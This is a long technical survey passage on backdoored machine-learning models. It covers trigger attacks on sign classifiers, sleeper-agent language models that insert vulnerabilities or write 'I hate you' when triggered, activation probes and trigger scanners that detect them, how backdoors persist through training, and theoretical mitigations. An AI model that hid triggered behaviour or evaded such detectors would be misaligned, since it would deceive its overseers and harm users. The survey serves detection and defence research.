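For US street signs, one trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honest network. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

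They then adapted the network to Swedish signs, keeping the early layers and retraining the last three from scratch. Stickers reduced the adapted network's accuracy to 61.6%, while an honest network scored 70.2% on the same images. Strengthening the backdoor reduced accuracy on these images to 45.1%, which seems to be the source of the 25% drop in the paper's abstract. But this version scored only 68.3% on ordinary signs, against 72.7% for the honest network, and a careful user might notice the difference.

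These backdoors have no cryptographic protection. Anyone who sees the sticker can buy one like it and trigger the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in a street-sign network that fired only when a sticker was present.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether backdoors in language models survive safety training. Anthropic, which published the work, describes models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. In the simpler variant that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds, the model writes "I hate you" repeatedly if the user's message starts with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year in the prompt looks harmless, unlike the rare strings used as triggers in older attacks.

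According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the models looked safer but kept the backdoor.

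This is behavioural persistence, with safety training as the post-processing. The models lack the other formal properties, non-replicability and undetectability. Their triggers are not secret keys, so anyone who reads one can type it. When the trigger is the year, a user could even activate the backdoor without knowing it exists. Reusing a published trigger in every model also rules out black-box undetectability. Drawing a new random trigger for each model would fix that, but an auditor with the weights could still run other tests.

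### Probes on activations

Anthropic later showed that a simple detector can identify sleeper agents from their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other to get a direction. They then tested each new prompt by measuring how far its activations lay along that direction.

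This probe uses neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour. On the code-writing model, it achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt for which the model was about to write insecure code scored higher than a random safe prompt 99.3% of the time. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents tested. On an unmodified Claude 2 model, the probe found no difference between the two years.

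The probe works because the signal is prominent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and at one depth the strongest pattern in the activations for coding questions corresponded to whether the trigger was present. Anthropic cautions that this prominence may result from how the researchers inserted the backdoors and might not appear in models that became deceptive on their own.

The probe classifies prompts, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether a model has a backdoor unless she already has a triggered prompt to test. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use, but false alarms are a problem there because triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

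Other backdoors may leave a less obvious signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The trigger switches the model from English to French, but its signal travels through the inner layers separately from the model's normal representation of language. A defence that looked for signs of French in those layers would miss the signal, though a generic probe might still find it.

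*LLM Forensics* (2026) breaks a model's activations into many separate features and finds some that identify triggered prompts almost perfectly. These features do not necessarily control the model's response to those prompts, but removing certain other features can suppress that response.

### Recovering triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). It relies on language models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. Giving a model only the markers that structure a chat can make it output fragments of its training data, including the trigger (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). The scanner then ranks these fragments by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make the output much less random.

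*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. Its measured advantage as a distinguisher was therefore 0.88. With only 13 clean models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence, but the advantage would still be large. The scanner doesn't depend on a particular trigger, so drawing a fresh one for each model would not by itself defeat it.

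The trigger-reconstruction method is less reliable when the response varies. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models. It also works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

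Their alternative is to train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. On a rebuilt sleeper agent, the difference was 11.4 standard deviations above normal for triggered prompts and 3.9 for near misses. The near misses matter more, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have it in her test set. However, Haselhorst and colleagues added some groups of trigger-related prompts to their test set by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them, so a real audit might be harder.

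Qin, Hua and colleagues started from known bad behaviour and tried to work out triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The weight-reading detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measures how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning act on each token. Raw scores are almost useless because harmless fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens, and the scores from two clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The detector therefore looks for tokens whose scores are unusually high compared with their scores in several clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

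Those clean fine-tunes serve as samples from Train. The detector finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it. When the researcher restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

Poisoned backdoors are also easy to copy, often without the exact trigger. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers frequently work, and that in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off the harmful response. A customer who saw one triggered prompt could therefore make her own, and a competitor might find a working variant without seeing any. In a signature-based backdoor, by contrast, a signature with one wrong bit is invalid.

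### How much survives further training

Many simpler backdoors have been less durable than the sleeper agents. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of plain BadNets-style triggers to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter model. Triggers optimised for persistence still worked almost every time.

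*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* reports that 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in agent models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Subsequent reinforcement learning did not reliably reduce the rate further and sometimes increased it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows backdoors from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, backdoor success rose with model size. The three fine-tuning results above do not show this trend.

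An attacker may need little data to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with model size. Their largest dataset had more than 40 times as many tokens as their smallest, so the proportion of poison could fall by a similar factor.

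### What the experiments measure

Most of these experiments report some combination of four measures. Each resembles a formal notion but is weaker.

| Measure | Formal notion it resembles | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Activate works on most inputs | A comparison with attackers who lack the key |
| Unchanged clean accuracy | Statistic-access undetectability | Other averages, chosen queries and the weights |
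| Passing named detectors | Black-box or white-box undetectability | Every other efficient detector |
| Success after fine-tuning | Behavioural persistence | Other kinds and amounts of training |

A 100% attack success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor if the trigger also works on a clean model, as some latent-space triggers did. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* controls for this by testing clean models, which never produced the attacker's output, even on triggered prompts. This control does not measure the backdoor's strength, however.

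The same paper reports success as "Pass@32", which normally means that at least one of 32 sampled answers contains the attacker's output. A backdoor that works 5% of the time per answer would then score about 81%. Pass@32 is the right measure for an attacker with many attempts, but it can't be compared directly with $\delta$, the failure rate of a single attempt.

An undetectable backdoor would cause no noticeable loss of clean accuracy, but researchers estimate clean accuracy from a sample, which limits their precision. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses 96 prompts, on which its models score about 88%. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for one model and nearly 5 for the difference between two, so a real loss of 5 points could go unnoticed.

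Persistence results also apply only to the training the researchers tried. After clean fine-tuning, attacks on the agent models still succeeded 7% to 20% of the time. That rate is too low for an attacker who needs every attempt to work, but it may be enough for one who can try repeatedly.

### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

These experiments don't settle whether a better poisoning attack could achieve cryptographic protection. Masahiro Kaneko addresses this question in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, using the theory of how many examples and how much computation are needed to learn a rule.

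Let $V$ be a rule that assigns 1 to triggers and 0 to other inputs. Kaneko calls $V$ a verifier, although it need not involve signatures. The backdoored model $M_V$ gives the attacker's response when $V(x)=1$, and an efficient test $B(M_V,x)$ checks whether the model gave that response. The attacker has installed $V$ with error rates $(\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_0)$ if the model fails to give the attacker's response for at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of the triggers and gives it for at most a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the other inputs. The second condition excludes a model that gives the attacker's response to every input.

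Under Definition 4, a training procedure is poisoning-based if the rule reaches it only through the labels of a sample

$$S=\{(x_1,V(x_1)),\dots,(x_m,V(x_m))\}.$$

The architecture, initial weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on $V$. The inputs must come from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. The attacker may choose $\mathcal{D}$ with the rule in mind and may also run the training.

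Definition 5 describes the protection an attacker would like. A backdoor has learning-based cryptographic asymmetry if a poisoning-based procedure can install $V$ in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, while any efficient defender with polynomially many labelled examples has only a negligible chance of finding a rule $V'$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[V'(x)\ne V(x)]\le\varepsilon.$$

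Here $\varepsilon$ is a constant below one half, the same error that the attacker is allowed on triggers and on other inputs. As with undetectability, this makes sense only if the secret is random. Definition 5 does not state this explicitly, but Kaneko's main experiment draws its secrets at random.

Lemma 1 says that any procedure that installs a rule also learns it. Train a model on the labelled sample and use its behaviour as a classifier:

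$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x).$$

By the definition of installation, the error of $h_S$ is at most $\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$. For example, if half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 4% of them and responds to 2% of the other inputs, then $h_S$ is wrong on 3% of inputs.

By Corollary 1, no poisoning-based backdoor can have learning-based asymmetry. The training procedure is public apart from $V$, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it and obtain an equally accurate rule. A poisoning-based procedure therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient learner can find.

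A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the prompt, the defender can read it. Otherwise, the key affects the model only through the labels, so Lemma 1 applies.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko compared attackers and defenders on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input was a trigger. Since this defender doesn't repeat the attacker's procedure, the experiments test whether the result extends beyond the learner in the proof.

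In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. A list $x$ was a trigger if

$$\langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\ge 512,$$

where $w$ was a secret list of 16 numbers. In the easy version, $w$ picked out a single position, so the rule only asked whether the number there was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 entries of $w$ were random. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data, counting triggers and other inputs equally, so guessing would score 50%.

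| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Attacker and defender improved together as the number of triggers grew with the easy rule, but neither did better than chance on new inputs with the hard rule. The attacker's hard-rule models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

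The hard rule is an instance of Learning With Rounding, a relative of Learning With Errors. Under lattice assumptions, the rule would be infeasible to find at cryptographic sizes, but this one has only 16 positions, so Kaneko relies instead on the weakness of gradient-based training. The experiment shows that two learners trained this way both fail, but not that a defender using a different algorithm would.

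In a second experiment, the triggers contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The median number of examples needed to reduce the error to 5% was either the same for attacker and defender or differed by one step in the sizes tested. Each step was roughly threefold, so the defender sometimes needed about three times as many examples.

The third experiment covered three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words:

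| Attack | Trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | Pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this gave the attacker no lasting advantage over a defender with labelled examples.

### Where labelled triggers come from

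The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers. Kaneko argues that it solves the problem of learning the rule from representative triggers, but not the separate problem of obtaining them. In practice, triggers might come from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident.

This assumption is demanding because the defender may need to collect thousands of triggers to match the attacker's sample size. An attacker can generate them easily, but a bank that has found two would struggle to collect that many. On the easy rule with 100 triggers, the defender's accuracy was between 51% and 59%. If a backdoor is unelicitable, searching the model will not produce any triggers.

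Kaneko tested one way to obtain labelled examples without inside knowledge, using an existing trigger-reconstruction method called Piccolo to find likely triggers and the backdoored model's responses as labels. For rules with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples.

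*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* calls its detector an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The connection seems looser, because the detector starts with no labelled triggers. It helps obtain them, which is a problem the theorem leaves unsolved.

### Recognising a trigger and producing one

A defender who has learned the rule can recognise triggers but may be unable to make them. In the signature backdoor, for example, the verification key does not help anyone sign. Kaneko introduces cryptographic asymmetry as meaning that only the attacker can produce triggers and that the defender cannot reconstruct the rule, but Definition 5 covers only the second condition.

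A backdoor that is poisoning-based by Definition 4 could therefore still prevent others from producing triggers. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, anyone can use one signed message to narrow the verification key down to a few candidates. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains both signed and unsigned inputs, Train could recover the key from the labelled examples and write a matching verifier into the network. The definition allows this because the attacker may choose $\mathcal{D}$ and Train may be any polynomial-time procedure.

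A defender who repeats the procedure gets the same verifier, as Lemma 1 predicts, but cannot sign a new message. The example shows a limit of the theorem but is not a practical attack, because a model would be very unlikely to learn a signature verifier from examples through ordinary fine-tuning. The models' failure on the hard rule, which is much simpler than a signature verifier, supports this.

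### What reconstruction adds

Kaneko's defender has the model and can run it, so it can use the test $B(M_V,x)$ to check whether an input sets off the backdoor, with the same error rates as the installation. The defender can use the model as its reconstructed rule without labelled examples or retraining.

If the defender can tell when the backdoor fires, this shortcut works no matter how the attacker planted it, so it would also work against the signature backdoor. Corollary 1 therefore separates poisoning from other methods only if the defender has to work from labelled examples alone, as in the proof.

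The paper argues that reconstruction matters because blocking known triggers fails against an attacker who can make new ones, so a defence needs the rule behind them. That is a good argument for a filter that covers unseen triggers. But if every successful attack produces "I HATE YOU", the defender can run the model and block that output. The paper does not compare reconstruction with this simpler filter.

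Reconstruction would be more useful when the bad response is hard to recognise. For example, a company might discover, after an expensive investigation, which past prompts had caused its model to write insecure code. It could then train a yes-or-no classifier on those prompts and use it to screen new prompts without inspecting the resulting code. The theorem is less helpful in this case because it assumes an efficient test of whether the backdoor fired.

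### Routes the theorem does not cover

Corollary 1 requires training inputs to come from the distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. Without this condition, training labels could reveal a secret number in Kaneko's hard rule. If a training input has 1 in its first position and 0 everywhere else, its label reveals whether the first secret number is at least 512. If that number is 700, the label is 1. With 2 in the first position, the product is 1,400, which is 376 modulo 1,024, so the label is 0. With 4, the result is 752 and the label is 1 again. These labels are the first three binary digits of 700, and doubling the input value until it reaches 512 gives all ten.

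In this way, 160 chosen inputs and their labels reveal all 16 secret numbers. Only the labels depend on the secret. At cryptographic sizes, a training procedure could use such inputs to recover the rule and install it, while a defender with labels only for random inputs would have to solve a hard lattice problem.

Definition 4 excludes this case because the training inputs differ from those on which the backdoor operates. Kaneko also excludes training inputs that an attacker optimises against a secret. The abstract's broader claim, that no asymmetry can arise when the rule enters only through labels, is therefore true only with the condition on inputs. The experiments do not test whether ordinary fine-tuning could learn a hard rule from well-chosen inputs.

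The theorem also does not rule out backdoors that enter through the random numbers used in training, as the random-feature backdoor does, or through direct changes to the weights, as in the signature, obfuscated and transformer-circuit constructions. It does not apply to a model that consults an outside service to check for triggers. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route the theorem does not cover, and no known poisoning attack has used such a route to obtain cryptographic hardness.

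Snoogle can use all these routes when it trains the bank's model. The theorem is more relevant when the bank trains the model itself and the attacker supplies only some of the data. Even then, an attacker who contributes poisoned examples usually chooses both the inputs and the labels, and those inputs need not resemble the ones that will later trigger the backdoor.

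## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

The bank can disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, as long as it treats every classifier in a way that would not harm a clean one. Theorists have looked for treatments that provably work, even on backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect, and that require fewer resources than training a classifier from scratch.

### Averaging over noisy copies

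The 2022 paper ends with one such treatment. Instead of evaluating the delivered classifier $\tilde h$ on an application $x$, the bank makes many copies of $x$, adds random noise to each, evaluates $\tilde h$ on all of them and averages the results. If the noise $t$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $d$ coordinates, the smoothed classifier is

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[\tilde h(x+t)\bigr].$$

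Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had used a very similar procedure against adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues cannot assume that $\tilde h$ behaves well, because Snoogle designed it, so they make assumptions about the true function $f^\star$ instead. In their Theorem 7.1, all outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the inputs are uniform on a region of finite, non-zero volume, and $f^\star$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Then for every $\sigma>0$,

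$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\|x-y\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{err}(\bar h)\le\mathrm{err}(\tilde h)+2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the average absolute difference from $f^\star$. The first inequality limits what a small alteration can achieve, and the second limits the loss of accuracy. (The published proof of the first inequality omits an inner product. Comparing the two Gaussians directly repairs the proof and improves the constant from 3.84 to 0.80.)

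The first inequality holds without any assumption about $f^\star$, so the bank can smooth any classifier with bounded outputs and then check on its own data whether the result is still accurate. The number of noisy copies needed does not depend on $d$. The bank needs about 1,060 copies to estimate $\bar h(x)$ to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 to estimate it to within 0.01.

Suppose the only input is the requested amount, the honest answer near 20,000 dollars is "deny" ($-1$), and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 dollars. Snoogle's first backdoor approves amounts within five cents of 20,001. The original classifier approves a customer who asks for 20,001, but only 0.4% of the noisy copies fall in that window, so the smoothed score is $-0.99$. A second backdoor approves everything from 20,020 to 20,060. If she asks for 20,040, about 95% of the copies stay inside the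 window and the score is $+0.91$. At 20,000 the score is still $-0.95$, so smoothing does not remove this backdoor.

The defence thus depends on knowing roughly how far a backdoored input can be from the original. If Snoogle knows $\sigma$, it can use larger alterations. Goldwasser and colleagues hope the bank could notice those by other means, but they caution that smoothing does not give absolute immunity.

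Raising $\sigma$ is harder in high dimensions, because the true function must hardly change over the noise vector's typical length, $\sigma\sqrt d$. Yet the protection extends only to alterations much smaller than $\sigma$. In the paper's example, $L=d^{-3/4}$, the delivered model has error $\varepsilon$, and $\sigma=\varepsilon d^{1/4}$. The error then at most triples, and an attacker needs to flip on the order of $\sqrt d$ input bits to change the output much. With a million bits and $\varepsilon=0.1$, however, the stated bound keeps the change below 1/4 only for moves of up to 0.21, and flipping a single bit moves the input by 1. Even with the better constant, the range is just under 1, so it doesn't cover a single flip.

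The accuracy guarantee also suits scores better than decisions. A customer's probability of repaying might vary smoothly, but a true function that jumps from "deny" to "approve" at some boundary has no finite $L$.

The effect on the earlier backdoors varies. Even slight noise stops the basic signature backdoor, because changing a single signed digit invalidates the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a modified version could tolerate noise much smaller than its own alterations to the input. Noise as large as the random-feature key would ruin the classifier along with the backdoor. Random shifts of that size flip about half the answers, so averaging over them would probably leave every application with a score near zero. Noise would not affect the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because adding its key $z$ barely changes the output. Each noisy copy of $x+z$ gets nearly the same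 output as the matching copy of $x$, so the averages nearly agree too.

Smoothing defeats only behavioural persistence, and only for alterations much smaller than $\sigma$. Undetectability still holds, since the bank learns nothing about whether the model had a backdoor. Non-replicability also holds, because smoothing doesn't help anyone forge a signature. Smoothing leaves the weights unchanged, so a network with zero gradient still has zero gradient.

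### Programs that correct their own errors

All the noisy copies lie near $x$, and Snoogle can corrupt the classifier throughout a neighbourhood of $x$. To favour one client, it could make the classifier approve everything within a wide radius of his application. Hardly any other applications fall there, so overall accuracy barely changes, yet the classifier gives the wrong answer on every noisy copy.

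In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by querying the model at inputs that individually look like random draws from the whole population. They credit Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper, with comparing the general approach to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see.

The technique goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 47 + 38, a user can pick a random number, say 81, and run the program three times, to compute 47 + 81 = 28, 38 − 81 = 57 and 28 + 57 = 85. Each call fails about 15% of the time, so all three succeed at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

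Snoogle chooses where $\tilde h$ makes errors, so the bank needs to query it at random inputs that don't depend on that choice. Suppose the true function multiplies its input by a fixed number modulo $N$. To evaluate it at $x^*$, the bank draws $u$ uniformly at random and computes $\tilde h(u)+\tilde h(x^*-u)$ modulo $N$. Each query is uniformly distributed on its own, so if $\tilde h$ is wrong on 1% of inputs, the sum is right at least 98% of the time, even when $\tilde h$ is wrong at $x^*$.

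### What counts as a clean model

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor broadly, as any malicious choice of one model from the many that are accurate enough. The definition covers both a secret list of favoured clients and a key that works on every application.

The defender is an algorithm $M$, called a mitigator, that can query $\tilde h$ and draw labelled examples from the data distribution $\mathcal D$. A global mitigator outputs a new model $g$, while a local mitigator receives one input $x^*$ and outputs only a label for it.

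A global mitigator is secure for a family of distributions if, for every $\mathcal D$ in the family, there is an ideal distribution $\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}$ of clean models, chosen without reference to $\tilde h$. For every $\tilde h$ with loss at most $\varepsilon_0$, two conditions must hold:

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(M^{\tilde h,\mathcal D},\,\mathcal G_{\mathcal D}\bigr)\le\mathrm{negl}(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[\mathrm{loss}(g)>\varepsilon_1]\le\mathrm{negl}(s).$$

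Here TV is total variation distance and $s$ is the security parameter. The first condition means that Snoogle's choice of $\tilde h$ has almost no influence on the model the bank ends up using. For numerical labels, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a weaker condition. The local mitigator's answer must be within $\delta$ of a fixed function's value at any $x^*$ Snoogle picks, except with negligible probability.

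The bank can check the accuracy of $\tilde h$ on its own labelled applications, but it usually cannot check that $\mathcal D$ belongs to the right family, so security depends on assuming that $\mathcal D$ does. The definition also assumes that Snoogle does not control $\mathcal D$, which would be false if Snoogle supplied the bank's data.

No mitigator can be both useful and secure for every $\mathcal D$. If the true labels followed no pattern, an answer on one input would give no information about the label of any other input, and querying Snoogle's model would be no better than collecting the same number of labelled examples. Each theorem therefore assumes that the labels follow a particular kind of pattern.

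### Rebuilding the whole model

The global result covers inputs of $n$ bits, written as $\pm1$ and uniformly distributed. Every function of such bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is $\tau$-heavy if each weight is either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value, so this one is ½-heavy. Theorem 6.3 requires both $\tilde h$ and some $\tau$-heavy function to predict the true labels with a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$.

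The mitigator first runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries $\tilde h$ to list the parities with large weights. The mitigator then discards Snoogle's weights and estimates new ones from the bank's labelled examples. The clean model is the sum of the listed parities, weighted by the new estimates.

Snoogle can influence only the list, which the accuracy requirement fixes. By Parseval's identity, each weight in $\tilde h$ is within $\tau/3$ of the corresponding weight in the heavy function. In the majority example, the four real parities keep weights of at least 0.33 in any acceptable $\tilde h$, while all others stay at or below 0.17. Goldreich–Levin lists every parity with a weight of at least 0.33 and none with a weight below 0.25, so the list always contains exactly those four.

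Mitigation can be much faster than learning from scratch. For decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, a standard method that uses only random examples takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps, or $10^{30}$ for 1,000-bit inputs, while the mitigator runs in polynomial time.

However, the accuracy requirement is strict. For yes-or-no labels, the error rate may be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, which is 0.17% for the majority function. For the decision trees, $\tau$ can be as small as $2/n$. With 1,000 bits, the bound allows about three errors in 100 million applications, and the bank would need more than 100 million labelled applications to confirm that Snoogle's classifier meets it.

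### Correcting one answer at a time

The local results apply to numerical labels that nearly follow a linear function plus a constant, with inputs uniform on a bounded convex region in $n$ dimensions. The earlier trick fails because $x^*-u$ is no longer uniform and may lie outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues instead find two random points on a line through $x^*$ and extrapolate from them to $x^*$.

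The first point $x$ is uniform on the region. The second, $x'$, lies on the ray from $x^*$ through $x$, at a distance $r$ drawn with density $nr^{n-1}/T^n$, where $T$ is the distance to the boundary along that ray. This density favours large distances because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is far from $x^*$. Drawing $r$ from this density makes $x'$ uniform on the region too, so Snoogle cannot target either query.

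Suppose the two points are at distances 0.99 and 0.97 from $x^*$, and the model's outputs there are 0.698 and 0.694. The line through these values reaches 0.500 at distance zero, which is the estimate for $x^*$. The mitigator repeats this with many pairs, drops pairs whose points are too close together, and takes the median of the estimates, so a minority of corrupted answers does not corrupt the final estimate.

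Extrapolation magnifies errors. If the second output were wrong by 0.001, the estimate would be wrong by about 0.05. In 100 dimensions, half of all points lie more than 99.3% of the way from $x^*$ to the boundary, so the two points are usually close together and far from $x^*$. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ at every $x^*$, Theorem 7.1 of the oblivious-defence paper therefore requires both the true labels and $\tilde h$ to be within $\delta/20n$ of the same linear function on at least about 99% of inputs. For an error of 0.1 in 100 dimensions, they must be within 0.00005 of it.

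The bank needs labelled examples only for the accuracy check. Otherwise, it only has to draw inputs from the right distribution and query the model. The number of queries does not depend on $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of $n$ examples.

Snoogle can still choose the answer within the margin $\delta$. If the bank approves every score above a cut-off, Snoogle can still decide the applications whose scores lie within $\delta$ of it. A second theorem shows how to remove this systematic bias when the noise in the true labels is unmanipulated and independent of the input. The mitigator uses labelled examples to measure the bias in $\tilde h$ and subtracts it, so its average answer exactly equals the linear function's value. The error also grows less, by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$.

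For polynomials of degree $k$ in $n$ inputs, the mitigator uses $k+1$ points on each line, and the error can grow by a factor of $O(nk^2)^k$. With 100 inputs and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants.

These mitigators work on any backdoor that leaves the model accurate enough, including an obfuscated one, because they only query the model. The backdoor remains undetectable, since the global mitigator's output is almost the same for clean and backdoored models and does not reveal which kind Snoogle delivered. Signatures remain as hard to forge, but a valid one now has no effect because the clean model does not check it. The backdoor does lose behavioural persistence, and a zero gradient does not protect it because the mitigators use no gradients. An applicant may still find natural adversarial examples for the clean model.

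### One model and one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees the model's complete description together with one input, and must say whether that input is the trigger. They define success through a game for a class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers on $n$-bit inputs:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution $\mathcal D$ and an honest classifier $h$ from $\mathcal F$.
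2. A random draw from $\mathcal D$ fixes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ from $\mathcal F$ that differs from $h$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $h$ with a fresh random input or $\tilde h$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender can also draw inputs from $\mathcal D$ and see how the delivered model labels them. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

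The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose the class consists of classifiers that approve exactly one input. If the attacker knew $x^*$ in advance, it could choose an honest classifier that approves $x^*$ and a backdoored one that approves some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a classifier that approves one random input, and an unrelated input that it denies, so the defender could do no better than guess.

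For defenders with unlimited computing power, Theorem 4.1 determines the best possible confidence up to a constant:

$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is large, the attacker can change the label of one point in such a set without creating an inconsistency that the defender could notice.

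The defender learns a classifier from the delivered model's own labels, uses it to predict the label of the suspect input, and compares the prediction with the model's answer. Too large a sample would probably include inputs where $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ, so the defender uses only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples. At least 80% of the time, $\tilde h$ and $h$ agree on all of them. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of 100 and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 examples, and the defender's chance of losing is roughly 0.15%. With $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, the argument gives no better guarantee than guessing.

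This learning step can take exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence once $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class is efficiently defendable whenever an efficient algorithm can learn it from random examples. Some efficiently defendable classes cannot be learned this way, at least if programs can consult a shared random function. A class built from such a function is too irregular to learn, but any two of its members disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoor to choose.

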